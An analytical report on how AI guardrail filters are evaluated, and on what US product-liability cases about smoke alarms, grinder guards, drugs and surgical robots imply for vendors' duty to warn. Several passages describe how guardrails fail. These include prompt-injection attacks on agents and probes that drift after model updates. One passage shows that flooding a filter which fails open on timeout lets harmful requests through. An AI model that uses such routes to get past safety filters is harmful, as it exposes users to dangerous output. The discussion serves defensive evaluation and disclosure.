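Even a miss rate measured on the right kind of text may not predict what happens when an agent is in use, because the agent can respond to a block by trying something else. Ray ran an agent through 949 combinations of a task and an attack, first without a filter and then with a small general-purpose model checking each proposed action. The filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's proposed actions, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25% to 18%.

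Much of the filter's blocking added no protection. In 560 of the runs, which involved office tasks, the filter blocked 85% of the actions, though no attack succeeded even without it. In a smaller rerun of 389 combinations, five attacks succeeded only when the filter was on. Vendors that sell guardrails for agents should therefore test them in a working agent and report how many tasks it completed as well as how many attacks were blocked.

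### Who produced the refusal

When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail has blocked the request or the model has declined to answer. Tests often count both kinds of refusal together and credit the total to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The guardrail's share of the refusals was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99%, depending on the test conditions. The condition that produced 99% gave the guardrail information it would never have in real use.

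This share doesn't directly measure how much harm the guardrail prevents, because it counts a blocked request in full even if the model would have refused it anyway. A system whose guardrail contributes nothing can still be safe if the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

The difference between a filter's refusals and the model's own matters most to a buyer when the model changes. Suppose a vendor demonstrates its filter on a shop's chatbot, which refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. If the chatbot refused 93 of the same 100 without the filter, the filter has added two refusals. A shop that credits the filter with all 95 may think it can safely switch to a cheaper model, and then find that the new model answers many of the requests the old one refused.

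The vendor can prevent this mistake by reporting results for the model alone, the guardrail alone and the two together. This takes little extra work because a guardrail usually returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, so a tester who has kept the replies can count the blocks afterwards.

### Disputed labels and figures that do not compare

Every miss rate depends on somebody's decision about what counts as harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that when AI models labelled the same samples as safe or unsafe, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. It cites earlier work in which people disagreed even more. When labels are this uncertain, a difference between miss rates of 5% and 8% may depend on who did the labelling. Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three AI models.

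Errors in a benchmark's labels can make a guardrail look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports its developers' review of 1,420 apparent errors the guardrail made on safety benchmarks. They concluded that in 77% of the apparent misses, the benchmark was wrong and the content was harmless, such as obvious exaggeration or a request to paraphrase a text. They found the benchmark wrong in only 3% of the apparent false alarms.

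The complaint is plausible, but the developers were judging their own product against their own written policy, and they reviewed only the cases where the guardrail and the benchmark disagreed. If the benchmark wrongly labelled a harmless message as harmful and the guardrail also flagged it, the review would have missed the error and the false alarm would still have counted as a success. A fairer review would also sample cases where the two agreed and use reviewers who did not know how the guardrail had classified each message.

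Even with agreed labels, a buyer may be unable to compare two products. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined six published defences for AI agents. Only three came with a usable false alarm rate, and each rate applied under different conditions. The study found that no two sets of results could be compared directly.

### A deployer's own traffic

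None of these tests used the hardware shop's messages. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 73% and a recall of 69% for a guardrail on examples written to be difficult, and cautions against treating these figures as rates for real traffic. Real messages could be easier than the examples, or harder in ways the examples don't cover.

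The shop's own logs can't show how often its guardrail is wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the share of messages a guardrail blocks is not an error rate, and that finding the error rates takes examples with known labels or an independent review. The original filter flags 10,890 of the hardware chain's million messages, or about 1.1%. A filter that flagged 10,890 harmless messages and missed every harmful one would block the same share.

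A reviewer could find the false alarms fairly quickly by reading a sample of the blocked messages. Misses are much harder to find because only about one in 10,000 messages the filter passes is a miss. A vendor's measured miss rate is therefore useful, even though it comes from someone else's traffic.

### Newer versions

An independent result can go out of date before a buyer reads it, and the buyer may have no way to tell. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of guardrails and general-purpose models, identifies many of the models by a dated version. But it identifies Azure AI Content Safety only by the name of its text-analysis function, and Lakera Guard only by "default policy". If Microsoft or Lakera later changes its filter, a reader can't tell from those labels whether the results still apply.

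A newer version can also be worse at a particular task. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules and found that the average F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.605. But on examples based on the EU's data protection law, recall fell from 60% for Llama Guard 2 to about 25% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 3% for Llama Guard 4. A deployer that relied on Llama Guard 2 to detect privacy problems would have lost nearly all of that protection by upgrading twice.

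Some guardrails are small classifiers that take the internal activity of the chatbot's own model as input, so updating that model can change how they perform even if the classifiers themselves stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of such classifiers to give a 1% false alarm rate and then updated the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which on the hardware chain's traffic would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of roughly 10,000.

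A common quality check would have missed all of this because it measures only whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. That hardly changed in any of the 18 cases, even though the scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this repair first, resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% without any new labelling. A vendor or deployer could easily do this after every update. They would still need to run labelled harmful prompts to learn how the update had changed the miss rate.

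## Two court cases on safety devices: a smoke alarm and a grinder guard

Smoke alarms and machine guards, like AI guardrails, reduce a danger that comes from something else. When such a device fails or someone removes it, an injured person may sue the manufacturer for not giving a warning. Two such US cases, one about a smoke alarm and one about a meat grinder, resemble two ways an AI filter can stop protecting people.

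### A fire that cut the power to the smoke alarm

In March 1976 Albin Laaperi bought a mains-powered smoke alarm from Sears and installed it in an upstairs bedroom. One night that December, a cord in his sons' closet short-circuited and started a fire. The short circuit also cut power to the alarm, which was on the same circuit, so it never sounded. Three boys died, and Laaperi's daughter Janet spent three weeks in hospital with burns. Nothing was wrong with the alarm, which worked when tested after the fire.

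Laaperi sued Sears and the manufacturer, Pittway. The trial judge rejected his other claims, including negligent design, and let the jury decide only whether the companies should have warned him. The jury awarded $1.8 million. In *Laaperi v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (Campbell, 1986), a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law upheld the verdicts for the three boys but ordered a new trial on the amount for Janet. The court had found no earlier case with similar facts.

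Campbell began with the familiar rule that a product may need a warning even if it works perfectly. The only purpose of a smoke alarm is to alert people to a fire. A family that does not know about the alarm's "inherent non-obvious limitations" may feel safer than it is. A jury could therefore find it negligent to sell the alarm without disclosing those limitations.

The fire killed the boys, but a manufacturer can still be liable for injuries "over and above" those that the accident would have caused anyway. Campbell relied for this rule on *Butler v. Pittway*, a 1985 ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. It let the occupants of a house try to prove that their alarm had sounded too late. A car maker can also be liable if a faulty seat belt makes a driver's injuries worse, even though the belt did not cause the crash. The alarm in *Butler* was allegedly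 defective and Laaperi's was not, but Campbell held that a missing warning can make injuries worse too.

A guardrail vendor that blames the model for dangerous advice would get the same answer. The hardware shop's customer would have to show only that a warning about the filter's limits would have prevented some or all of her injury, not that the filter wrote the advice.

**What counts as obvious.** The companies argued that everyone knows a mains-powered device stops when the power goes off. Campbell thought this so obvious for a neighbourhood power cut that no jury could find otherwise. But an average buyer might not realise that an electrical fault can start a fire and disable the alarm at the same time. The failure then comes from the danger that people buy an alarm for. He therefore treated the question as one for the jury, which had found that the risk was not obvious.

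Suppose a house has no power for about nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. If a candle starts a fire at a random moment, the chance that the alarm has no power is one in a thousand. But if a short circuit in the alarm's own wiring starts the fire, the alarm will fail nearly every time. A buyer who thinks only of ordinary power cuts will greatly overestimate the alarm's protection against fires that start in its wiring.

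**Whether a warning would have helped.** Laaperi was something of an electrical handyman, and the companies presented considerable evidence that he already understood the risk. Their duty to warn depended on what an average buyer would know, so this evidence did not affect it. But Laaperi could not recover if the warning would have told him nothing new. He testified that he had read the manual, had never thought about the problem, and would have put the alarm on its own circuit if the manual had told him to. When his lawyer asked whether he would have bought a back-up battery system, he answered, "I think I would have, yes." Campbell called this testimony self-serving but held that the jury could believe it.

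Campbell decided only that a reasonable jury could find for Laaperi, and he seems to have been somewhat reluctant. He remarked that his court might have accepted the companies' argument about obviousness in earlier days, which "some might say" were sounder.

### A leaflet that gave a 35% failure rate

Disclosing a failure rate may not be enough if the buyer cannot tell when the failures happen. BRK, which took over Pittway's alarm business, wrote in the leaflet for its best-selling smoke alarm that such alarms may not go off, or may go off too late, in as many as 35% of fires. Nathan and Jennifer Mercer had two of these alarms when a fire started in their children's bedroom in 1993. One son died and the other was severely burned. In *Mercer v. Pittway Corp* (McGiverin, 2000), the Iowa Supreme Court held that, despite the leaflet, a jury could find BRK negligent for not warning the Mercers.

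The Mercers' alarms were ionization models, which respond better to flaming fires than to smouldering ones because flames generally produce smaller smoke particles. BRK listed general reasons why an alarm might fail, such as dead batteries and closed doors, but did not mention this weakness. It did say on the box of its photoelectric alarm that this type is generally better at detecting smouldering fires. It also sold an alarm with both sensors for about $30, while the Mercers' model cost $6 to $10. BRK's acting chief executive testified that trying to educate buyers to that degree would confuse them.

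The 35% figure covered smoke alarms in general and every cause of failure, so it could not help anyone choose between the $10 alarm and the $30 one. A filter's overall miss rate can be too broad in the same way. If a filter misses 10% of all harmful messages but 60% of accidental advice to mix dangerous chemicals, the hardware shop needs to know the 60% figure.

The evidence against BRK was mixed. BRK's experts said that the fire was short and that the alarm had sounded, and a neighbour heard an alarm. Nathan Mercer also said he had felt unable to afford more alarms for the upstairs floor, so a better warning might not have persuaded him to buy them.

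The jury had found BRK half responsible for $8.8 million in compensation and added $12.5 million in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled out punitive damages. It also ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not checked whether the circumstances were similar before admitting 363 customer complaints about alarms that did not respond to smoke. Only 116 of the complaints came before the fire, and some involved alarms with no battery. But McGiverin accepted that complaints about similar failures could put a manufacturer on notice of a problem.

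When customers sent back alarms that had not responded to smoke, BRK gave them the industry's standard smoke-box test, and none failed. One of the Mercers' experts testified that the test used the kind of smoke that ionization alarms are good at detecting. Similarly, a guardrail vendor would find nothing wrong if it investigated complaints about missed Spanish messages by rerunning an English test set.

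In *Werner v. Pittway Corp*, also decided in 2000, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled for the same companies without a trial. An ionization alarm in the Werners' hallway had sounded during a smouldering fire. Linda Werner and her two daughters were awake in time to escape, but they walked past the front door twice while looking for her husband, Shawn. Linda and one daughter died. Shawn survived but had no memory of the fire, and he could not show that he had been asleep in the basement and dependent on the alarms there to wake him. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether BRK's warnings were adequate.

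Shawn had not read the boxes and had only glanced at the installation section of the manual, so he could not have relied on anything else BRK wrote there. New York Appellate Digest (2022) summarises a ruling about a man who severed his thumb with a router. He could not sue over the warnings in a manual he had never read, but his more general claim about missing warnings could proceed. A seller therefore needs to consider where people will see a warning as well as how to word it.

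### A meat grinder without its guard

Luis Liriano was 17, had recently immigrated to the United States, and had worked in a grocery store's meat department for one week when a grinder caught his hand in 1993. He lost the hand and part of his forearm. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder with a guard that kept hands away from the mechanism, but the store had removed it. Nothing on the machine warned against using it without the guard.

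In New York, a manufacturer is usually not liable for a product's design if someone else made the product dangerous by altering it after the sale. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) that this defence does not always defeat a claim that the manufacturer failed to warn users. The arguments against making manufacturers design for every later alteration are weaker, or do not apply, when manufacturers only have to warn.

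The case then returned to the federal court, where Hobart argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. In its own 1999 ruling, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the Second Circuit replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the same thing. The judges compared two road signs. A sign that warns only of a steep road adds nothing if drivers can see the hill, but one that also recommends a detour is still useful to them because they may not know about the other road.

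Likewise, a worker may know that a grinder can take off his hand but not know that the machine comes with a guard, that he can ask for the guard, and that nobody should use the machine without it. A manufacturer may have to tell him these things even if the danger is obvious.

Liriano offered no evidence that he or his employer would have obeyed such a warning, and the Second Circuit held that he did not need any. If conduct is negligent because it tends to cause a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a court can infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant then has to produce evidence that it did not. The judges took this rule from a 1920 case about a collision with an unlit buggy after dark. Hobart did not rebut the inference, so the verdict stood.

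Laaperi, by contrast, won partly on his own testimony about what he would have done. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the hardware shop's customer would start with an inference in her favour. The vendor would have to produce evidence that the shop would have ignored a warning, for example that it had ignored earlier ones.

The jury put 95% of the liability on Liriano's employer and 5% on Hobart. At a partial retrial, a jury assigned Liriano one third of the fault, which left Hobart with about 3% of the total. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for failing to warn even when the business that removed the protection is far more to blame.

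**Dangers that appear after the sale.** Hobart sold the grinder in or before 1961 and began putting warnings about the guard on new machines in 1962. It later learned that some buyers were forcibly removing their guards. New York law also requires manufacturers to warn about dangers they learn of after a sale. Abdus-Salaam (2016), in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, explained this duty by quoting the state court's opinion in Liriano's case. Manufacturers can learn more easily than buyers what dangers emerge in use and how people modify or misuse a product. Hobart could hear from hundreds of shops, while each shop knew only about its own machines.

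Other states have similar rules. The Iowa Legislature preserved a seller's duty to warn of dangers it discovers later, even if the product met the state of the art when it was sold. In New Jersey, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, a seller can avoid liability for a danger it discovers after the sale by giving an adequate warning.

### Objections, and a manufacturer that won

Critics thought the Second Circuit had gone much too far. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), an article about the ruling, points out that Hobart had fixed the guard to the grinder with three rivets. The guard had apparently stayed on for more than 30 years, until the employer removed it a few weeks before the accident. Bowbeer was a senior lawyer at the manufacturer 3M but wrote in a personal capacity.

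They worry mainly that the duty has no natural limit. If Hobart must mention the guard, it should presumably also mention every other part that an employer could remove or alter, and teach workers to recognise the changes. A teenager driving the shop's delivery van would need labels about its seat belts, airbags and brakes. Workers would stop reading, and warnings about hidden dangers would get lost among the obvious ones.

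Bowbeer and Killoran also object to the inference about causation, because Liriano could not read English. They add that the Second Circuit misused an article by the legal scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski. The article was about warnings that help people decide whether to use a product at all, mainly for hidden and unavoidable risks such as the side effects of drugs. Henderson was one of Hobart's lawyers in the state court, according to the list of counsel in Ciparick (1998), *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*.

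The objection about English is a good one, although a label might still have alerted a colleague or manager who could have replaced the guard. The worry about clutter applies less to software. Hobart had to fit its warnings on one machine, where everybody would see them, but a guardrail vendor can show a one-sentence warning only to someone who is about to switch the filter off.

A later grinder case ended in the manufacturer's favour. Isojon Khusenov was injured in May 2021 while using a Pro-Cut grinder (Gonzalez, 2023, *Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc*). According to the manufacturer's lawyers, the employer had sawn off the guard, there was no evidence that the manufacturer could have foreseen this, and labels on the machine warned against what Khusenov did (Whitfield & Eddy, *Matt Jacobson Successfully Defends Products Liability Client and Receives Judgment*). Hobart, by contrast, had put no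 warning about the guard on its machine, and it knew before Liriano's accident that buyers were removing guards.

The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Khusenov's design and warning claims in March 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) reports that the trial judge had excluded his expert's testimony on foreseeability, so a plaintiff with stronger evidence on that point might have done better. The appeals court's decision, *Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc*, is also a summary order, which has no precedential effect, so *Liriano* remains the more important ruling.

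### A filter that fails because of the attack

An AI filter can fail much as Laaperi's alarm did if it lets everything through when it runs out of time, as Microsoft's built-in filter for OpenAI's models does. Suppose the hardware shop's filter does this, and someone who wants instructions for making a poisonous gas sends the chatbot thousands of long messages at once. The filter can't check them all within its time limit, so the chatbot starts answering without it.

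The shop could not learn this from a figure for ordinary outages. Suppose the filter normally misses 10% of harmful messages and is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If outages had nothing to do with attacks, the overall miss rate would rise only from 10% to 10.09%. But if an attacker causes an outage, the filter misses 100% of the harmful messages sent during it. The shop's owner probably knows that online services sometimes fail, just as householders know about power cuts, but she may not realise that the people the filter is meant to stop can make it fail.

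Following Campbell's reasoning, the vendor should tell the shop that the filter passes messages when it times out, how much traffic causes this, and how to block replies until the filter recovers. Blocking replies is the equivalent of the back-up battery, but it would let an attacker shut down the chatbot by flooding it with traffic. A hardware shop would probably accept ten minutes without a chatbot, but a service that people use in emergencies might not. Deployers need to know about the timeouts to decide whether to block replies.

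### A deployer that loosens or switches off its filter

Suppose instead that a manager at the shop's parent chain gets tired of false alarms and switches the filter to a looser setting. She presumably realises that it will catch less, but she may not know that it will miss three times as much, or that she could avoid many of the false alarms by exempting the product names that cause them.

The vendor could put a notice beside the control: "In our tests, this setting missed 30% of harmful messages, compared with 10% at the default. If product names are causing false alarms, exempt them instead." Like the road sign with the detour, this notice warns of the risk and offers an alternative. Microsoft's newer labels describe the loosest of its three settings as the most restrictive, which would lead the manager to adjust the control in the wrong direction.

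A vendor would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee a change of threshold, because it supplies the control. New York courts have also considered protection that someone adjusted badly or planned to disable:

- In the New York Appellate Division's *Smith v. Minster Machine Co* (1996), a badly adjusted guard had left a press operator's hand exposed. The court held that the trial judge was wrong to dismiss the whole complaint, even though another company had supplied the guard.
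- The New York Appellate Division let a claim go ahead against a manufacturer that had learned of a customer's plan to disable its machine's safety devices. Whether the manufacturer had then given an adequate warning was a question of fact.

The vendor may deserve more of the blame if deployers turn the filter off because of its false alarms. New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* describes a case in which someone had removed the plastic safety shield from a post-hole digger. There was evidence that the shield was defective because it wore out too soon, and New York's highest court held that its removal did not automatically protect the manufacturer. A filter that keeps blocking customers who ask about nail guns gives a shop a similar reason to remove it.

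Once the filter is in use, a vendor that runs it on its own servers can send a warning much more easily than Hobart could. Bowbeer and Killoran quote the four conditions for a post-sale duty to warn in section 10 of the Restatement (Third). They argue that Liriano's case offered evidence of only one, that Hobart knew or should have known of the risk. The table applies the conditions to a vendor whose records show that many deployers have chosen the looser setting.

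| Condition for a duty to warn after sale | Hobart's old grinders, as Bowbeer and Killoran see them | A hosted filter on the looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows or should know of a substantial risk of harm | There was evidence that Hobart knew some employers were removing guards | The vendor can see the setting and can measure its miss rate |
| The seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk | The grinder had changed owners, and the danger was obvious | The vendor has each deployer's contact details, and the deployer may not know how much the filter now misses |
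| The warning can reach them, and they can act on it | The worker had little power over his employer's equipment | The vendor can send an email, and the deployer can change the setting in minutes |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | Tracing owners decades later would cost a great deal | Sending the warning costs little, though the risk depends on what the chatbot does |

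### Where the comparison is weak

These cases all involved serious physical injuries, but most of a filter's misses injure no one. If a chatbot insults a customer, the shop may lose some sales and be embarrassed. McGiverin repeated Iowa's rule that leaves such losses to contract law, so the rulings on alarms and grinders are little help to a shop that has lost only money.

A vendor might also prefer to compare itself to Goodyear. Abdus-Salaam recounts an earlier New York case in which Goodyear did not have to warn that its tyre could be dangerous on another company's defective wheel rim. Similarly, a vendor whose filter works with many companies' models might not have to warn about each model's faults. But the comparison would not excuse it from disclosing how its own filter behaves when it times out or runs at a looser setting.

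Another difference is that attackers, unlike fires, can exploit what a vendor discloses. Someone who learns how much traffic overwhelms a filter can send that much. The vendor could tell the public only that the filter lets messages through when it times out, and give the traffic figure to deployers privately. An attacker could still get the figure by opening an account, but it would be harder to find.

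Laaperi bought an alarm for his own home, while the usual buyer of a guardrail is a business whose customers bear much of the risk. Under Campbell's test, the duty to warn depends on what an average buyer knows. A bank's security engineers would probably ask what happens when a filter times out, but the owner of a hardware shop probably would not. A vendor that sells to both should not assume that every buyer knows what the engineers know.

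The customer at home could do even less with the information than Liriano, who worked at the grinder and could have asked for the guard. The customer cannot see the shop's filter or change its threshold, so a warning about either will protect her only if someone at the shop receives it and acts on it.

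## Drug makers, doctors and the duty to warn through an intermediary

A guardrail vendor usually has to warn the business that uses its product rather than that business's customers. Drug makers are in a similar position, because patients can't judge most of what a maker knows about a drug. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug, or of many medical devices, meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. If a doctor then fails to pass the warning on, the patient can sue the doctor but not the maker.

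A guardrail vendor would benefit from the same rule, because it could warn the deployer and owe nothing further to the deployer's customers. Whether courts should allow this depends largely on how much a deployer resembles a doctor.

### Two cases that drug makers lost

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, a 1967 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. Cornish took Sterling's arthritis drug Aralen daily for about four years and permanently lost part of her sight. The drug damages the retina in a small percentage of patients, and Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that affected only a few unusually sensitive people.

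Sellers of ordinary consumer goods had won with this argument. Most buyers who are allergic to an ingredient don't know it in advance, so a warning on the packet would not help them. But a doctor who knows the symptoms of a side effect can watch for them, and Cornish's injury developed slowly enough for this to matter. The doctor's involvement was therefore a reason to require a warning.

Sterling had added the risk to a product card that its sales staff gave to doctors from 1960. The jury could find that this was not enough, because doctors did not regularly consult the cards and might not notice a change. Sterling did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. Sterling also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The Eighth Circuit replied that Sterling was liable whatever the doctors had done if it had not made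 reasonable efforts to warn them. A guardrail vendor that discloses a new gap only by editing a page of its documentation would run the same risk that users would not notice the change.

In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later Anita developed polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth blamed a local outbreak, but a jury found that the vaccine had caused her polio. Wyeth had enclosed a warning with every ten-dose vial. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not normally pass it on, and she did not tell Anita's mother.

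Judge Wisdom, in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), accepted that drug makers normally have to warn only the doctor, who makes an "individualized medical judgment" based on knowing both the drug and the patient. Nobody at the clinic made such a judgment, and Wyeth had reason to know this. Its own expert witness testified that most people received the vaccine in mass programmes or at county clinics, which treated patients "assembly line" fashion. Wyeth therefore had to warn families itself or make sure the health department did. Judge Wisdom was following an earlier polio vaccine case, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Merrill, 1968), under which the maker could also meet its duty by obliging the buyer to give the warning.

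Courts have given three main reasons for letting a maker rely on a doctor:

- **Expertise.** A doctor can understand technical information that would confuse or needlessly frighten a patient.
- **Individual judgment.** A doctor weighs the risks and benefits for a particular patient.
- **Direct contact.** A doctor talks to the patient, who trusts the doctor's advice, and can explain the risks.

### When the maker must warn patients itself

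Carole MacDonald began taking Ortho's contraceptive pills in 1973, when she was 26. Three years later she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. Ortho's booklet for users mentioned abnormal blood clotting and damage to the brain but did not contain the word "stroke". The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynaecologist but not MacDonald.

In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Abrams, 1985), Massachusetts's highest court reinstated the verdict in the plaintiff's favour and gave five reasons for requiring makers of the birth control pill to warn users directly. Healthy women usually take an active part in choosing the pill, while the doctor's role is fairly passive. They may see the doctor only once a year. A conversation at that visit may not cover everything they need to know, or they may forget it. The risks are substantial, and the maker can easily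 reach users in writing.

Ortho argued that it had followed federal labelling rules, but Abrams held that compliance did not settle whether its warning was adequate. The dissenting judge pointed out that nearly every other court to consider contraceptive pills had applied the ordinary rule, so *MacDonald* is a minority position.

A drug maker can also weaken its own case for relying on doctors to warn patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (1999), a case about the contraceptive implant Norplant, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a maker that advertises a drug's effectiveness directly to consumers should not be "unqualifiedly relieved" of the duty to warn them. Guardrail vendors mostly advertise to businesses. But if a vendor had the shop display a badge reading "Protected by our safety filter" beside the chat window, it would be encouraging customers to trust the filter, and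 it would find it hard to argue that informing them was entirely the shop's job.

The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals went further in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007) and refused to adopt the doctrine. It thought that drug advertising and changes in the doctor-patient relationship had made the doctrine's justifications outdated. The state's legislature adopted the doctrine by statute in 2016, so *Karl* is no longer the law there, but its reasoning still has supporters. Girod, in a law review article, describes the argument that the doctrine grew out of a paternalistic style of medicine that no longer exists.

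### A surgical robot and the hospital that bought it

In 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci surgical robot, made by Intuitive Surgical. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 prostate removals by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and to avoid patients who had a body mass index above 30 or had already had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three lower abdominal operations. The surgery tore his rectal wall, he suffered serious complications, and he died about four years later.

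Intuitive had given Bildsten these warnings, and the jury found that it had not been negligent in warning him. But the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, so the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, based this duty on a state law that requires makers to provide adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the robot, so Intuitive had to warn it too.

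Owens also explained that the hospital needed the warnings because it decided which surgeons could use the robot and how much supervised practice they needed first. This hospital required two supervised operations, while two others in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons became confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. Warning the surgeon did not satisfy the duty to the hospital, because it is not a surgeon's job to pass on a maker's warnings. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs its own copy of the aircraft manual even though its pilots have one.

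The same problem can arise inside a company that deploys a guardrail. Usually the developer who connects the filter reads the vendor's technical documentation, and at a small shop that developer may be a freelancer hired for a week. Somebody else decides whether the chatbot should discuss chemicals. If the vendor tells only the developer that the filter does not look for dangerous advice given by accident, the shop's owner may never find out.

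Madsen, who dissented in part, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but argued that Taylor's widow could not sue over it, because the company did not owe that duty to the patient. On Madsen's view, a customer injured when a guardrail failed could not complain that the vendor had not warned the shop, though the shop itself could. The majority sent the widow's case back for trial, so it evidently thought she could rely on the duty.

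*Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. Even the state's hospital association had supported Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to choose a patient's procedure. That is true, but the hospital did decide who could operate the robot. A law firm's note on JD Supra suggests that the ruling may reach any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries. If so, it could apply to some guardrail vendors, though the ruling depends on the wording of one state's law and concerned an unusually complex and dangerous device.

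### A doctor who would have given the same advice

Michelle Himes had severe depression that kept getting worse despite treatment with at least nine drugs. Her doctor then gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times, using a device made by Somatics. She says the therapy caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that she had been warned only about short-term memory loss. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of the more serious risks. Somatics argued that a stronger warning would therefore have changed nothing.

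The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024). It held that a patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have passed the stronger warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. Courts should consider how ill she was, what alternatives remained and whether the treatment was well established. Groban accepted that it may be rare for a prudent patient to refuse a last-resort treatment that the doctor thinks necessary to save her life.

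Himes's own testimony that she would have refused is not enough, because hindsight may have influenced it. This test is stricter than the one in the smoke alarm case, where Campbell let the jury believe what Laaperi said he would have done. But Groban applied it only to drugs and medical devices and left open whether it should apply to other products.

If the same reasoning applied to guardrails, the hardware shop's customer would have a second way to prove causation. Suppose the vendor should have disclosed that its filter misses 60% of accidental advice to mix dangerous chemicals, and the shop's owner testifies that he would have kept the chatbot and the filter anyway. The customer could still argue that the owner would have put a line above the chat window telling people to check the label before mixing products, and that a prudent customer would have followed that advice.

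She would have a harder time if the owner never opened the vendor's emails. Somatics's lawyer claimed that Himes's doctor had never read any of the company's materials, but Groban did not decide whether this would defeat Himes's claim. (Experiments could measure how often professionals act on the warnings they do receive.) Boranian, who writes for a blog on drug and device law, stresses that the maker still owes its duty to the doctor and complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the ruling.

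### Industrial suppliers and the buyers they rely on

Suppliers of industrial goods also rely on buyers to pass on warnings, but courts protect them less than they protect drug makers. The sophisticated intermediary doctrine lets such a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer only when doing so is reasonable. The doctrine comes from comment n to section 388 of the Restatement (Second), under which the main question is whether the supplier took reasonable care to get the information to the people whose safety depends on it.

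William Webb handled cement pipes containing asbestos while working for a pipe supplier between 1969 and 1979. Nobody warned him about the dust, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville had made the pipes, which contained traces of crocidolite, the most dangerous kind of asbestos. Special Electric had brokered the sale of the crocidolite to Johns-Manville. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric.

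Special Electric argued that it had no need to warn Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products, about asbestos. In the California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the court set out what a supplier must prove to use this defence:

1. The supplier adequately warned the buyer, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
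2. The supplier actually relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product, and this reliance was reasonable.

Whether it was reasonable for the supplier to rely on the buyer to pass on the warning depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer was to do so, and whether the supplier could have warned people effectively itself.

The court upheld the verdict against Special Electric. Johns-Manville clearly knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence showed that it knew crocidolite was much more dangerous than other kinds. A Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. No evidence showed that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn even its own workers until the mid-1970s.

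A supplier that does more can succeed with this defence. The California Supreme Court described an earlier case about ski bindings that did not release properly with certain untreated boots. The maker had told a rental shop about the problem and how to recognise and treat the boots, but had not warned individual skiers. The maker won because it had no effective way to reach the skiers and the rental shop had its own duty to protect them.

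This doctrine requires more of a supplier than the medical one requires of a drug maker. A drug maker that has adequately warned a doctor normally does not have to show that it had good reason to expect the doctor to tell the patient. An industrial supplier has to prove that it reasonably relied on the buyer, and it can't ignore evidence that the buyer may not pass the warning on. A buyer may well have a financial reason to withhold a warning that would make its own product less attractive.

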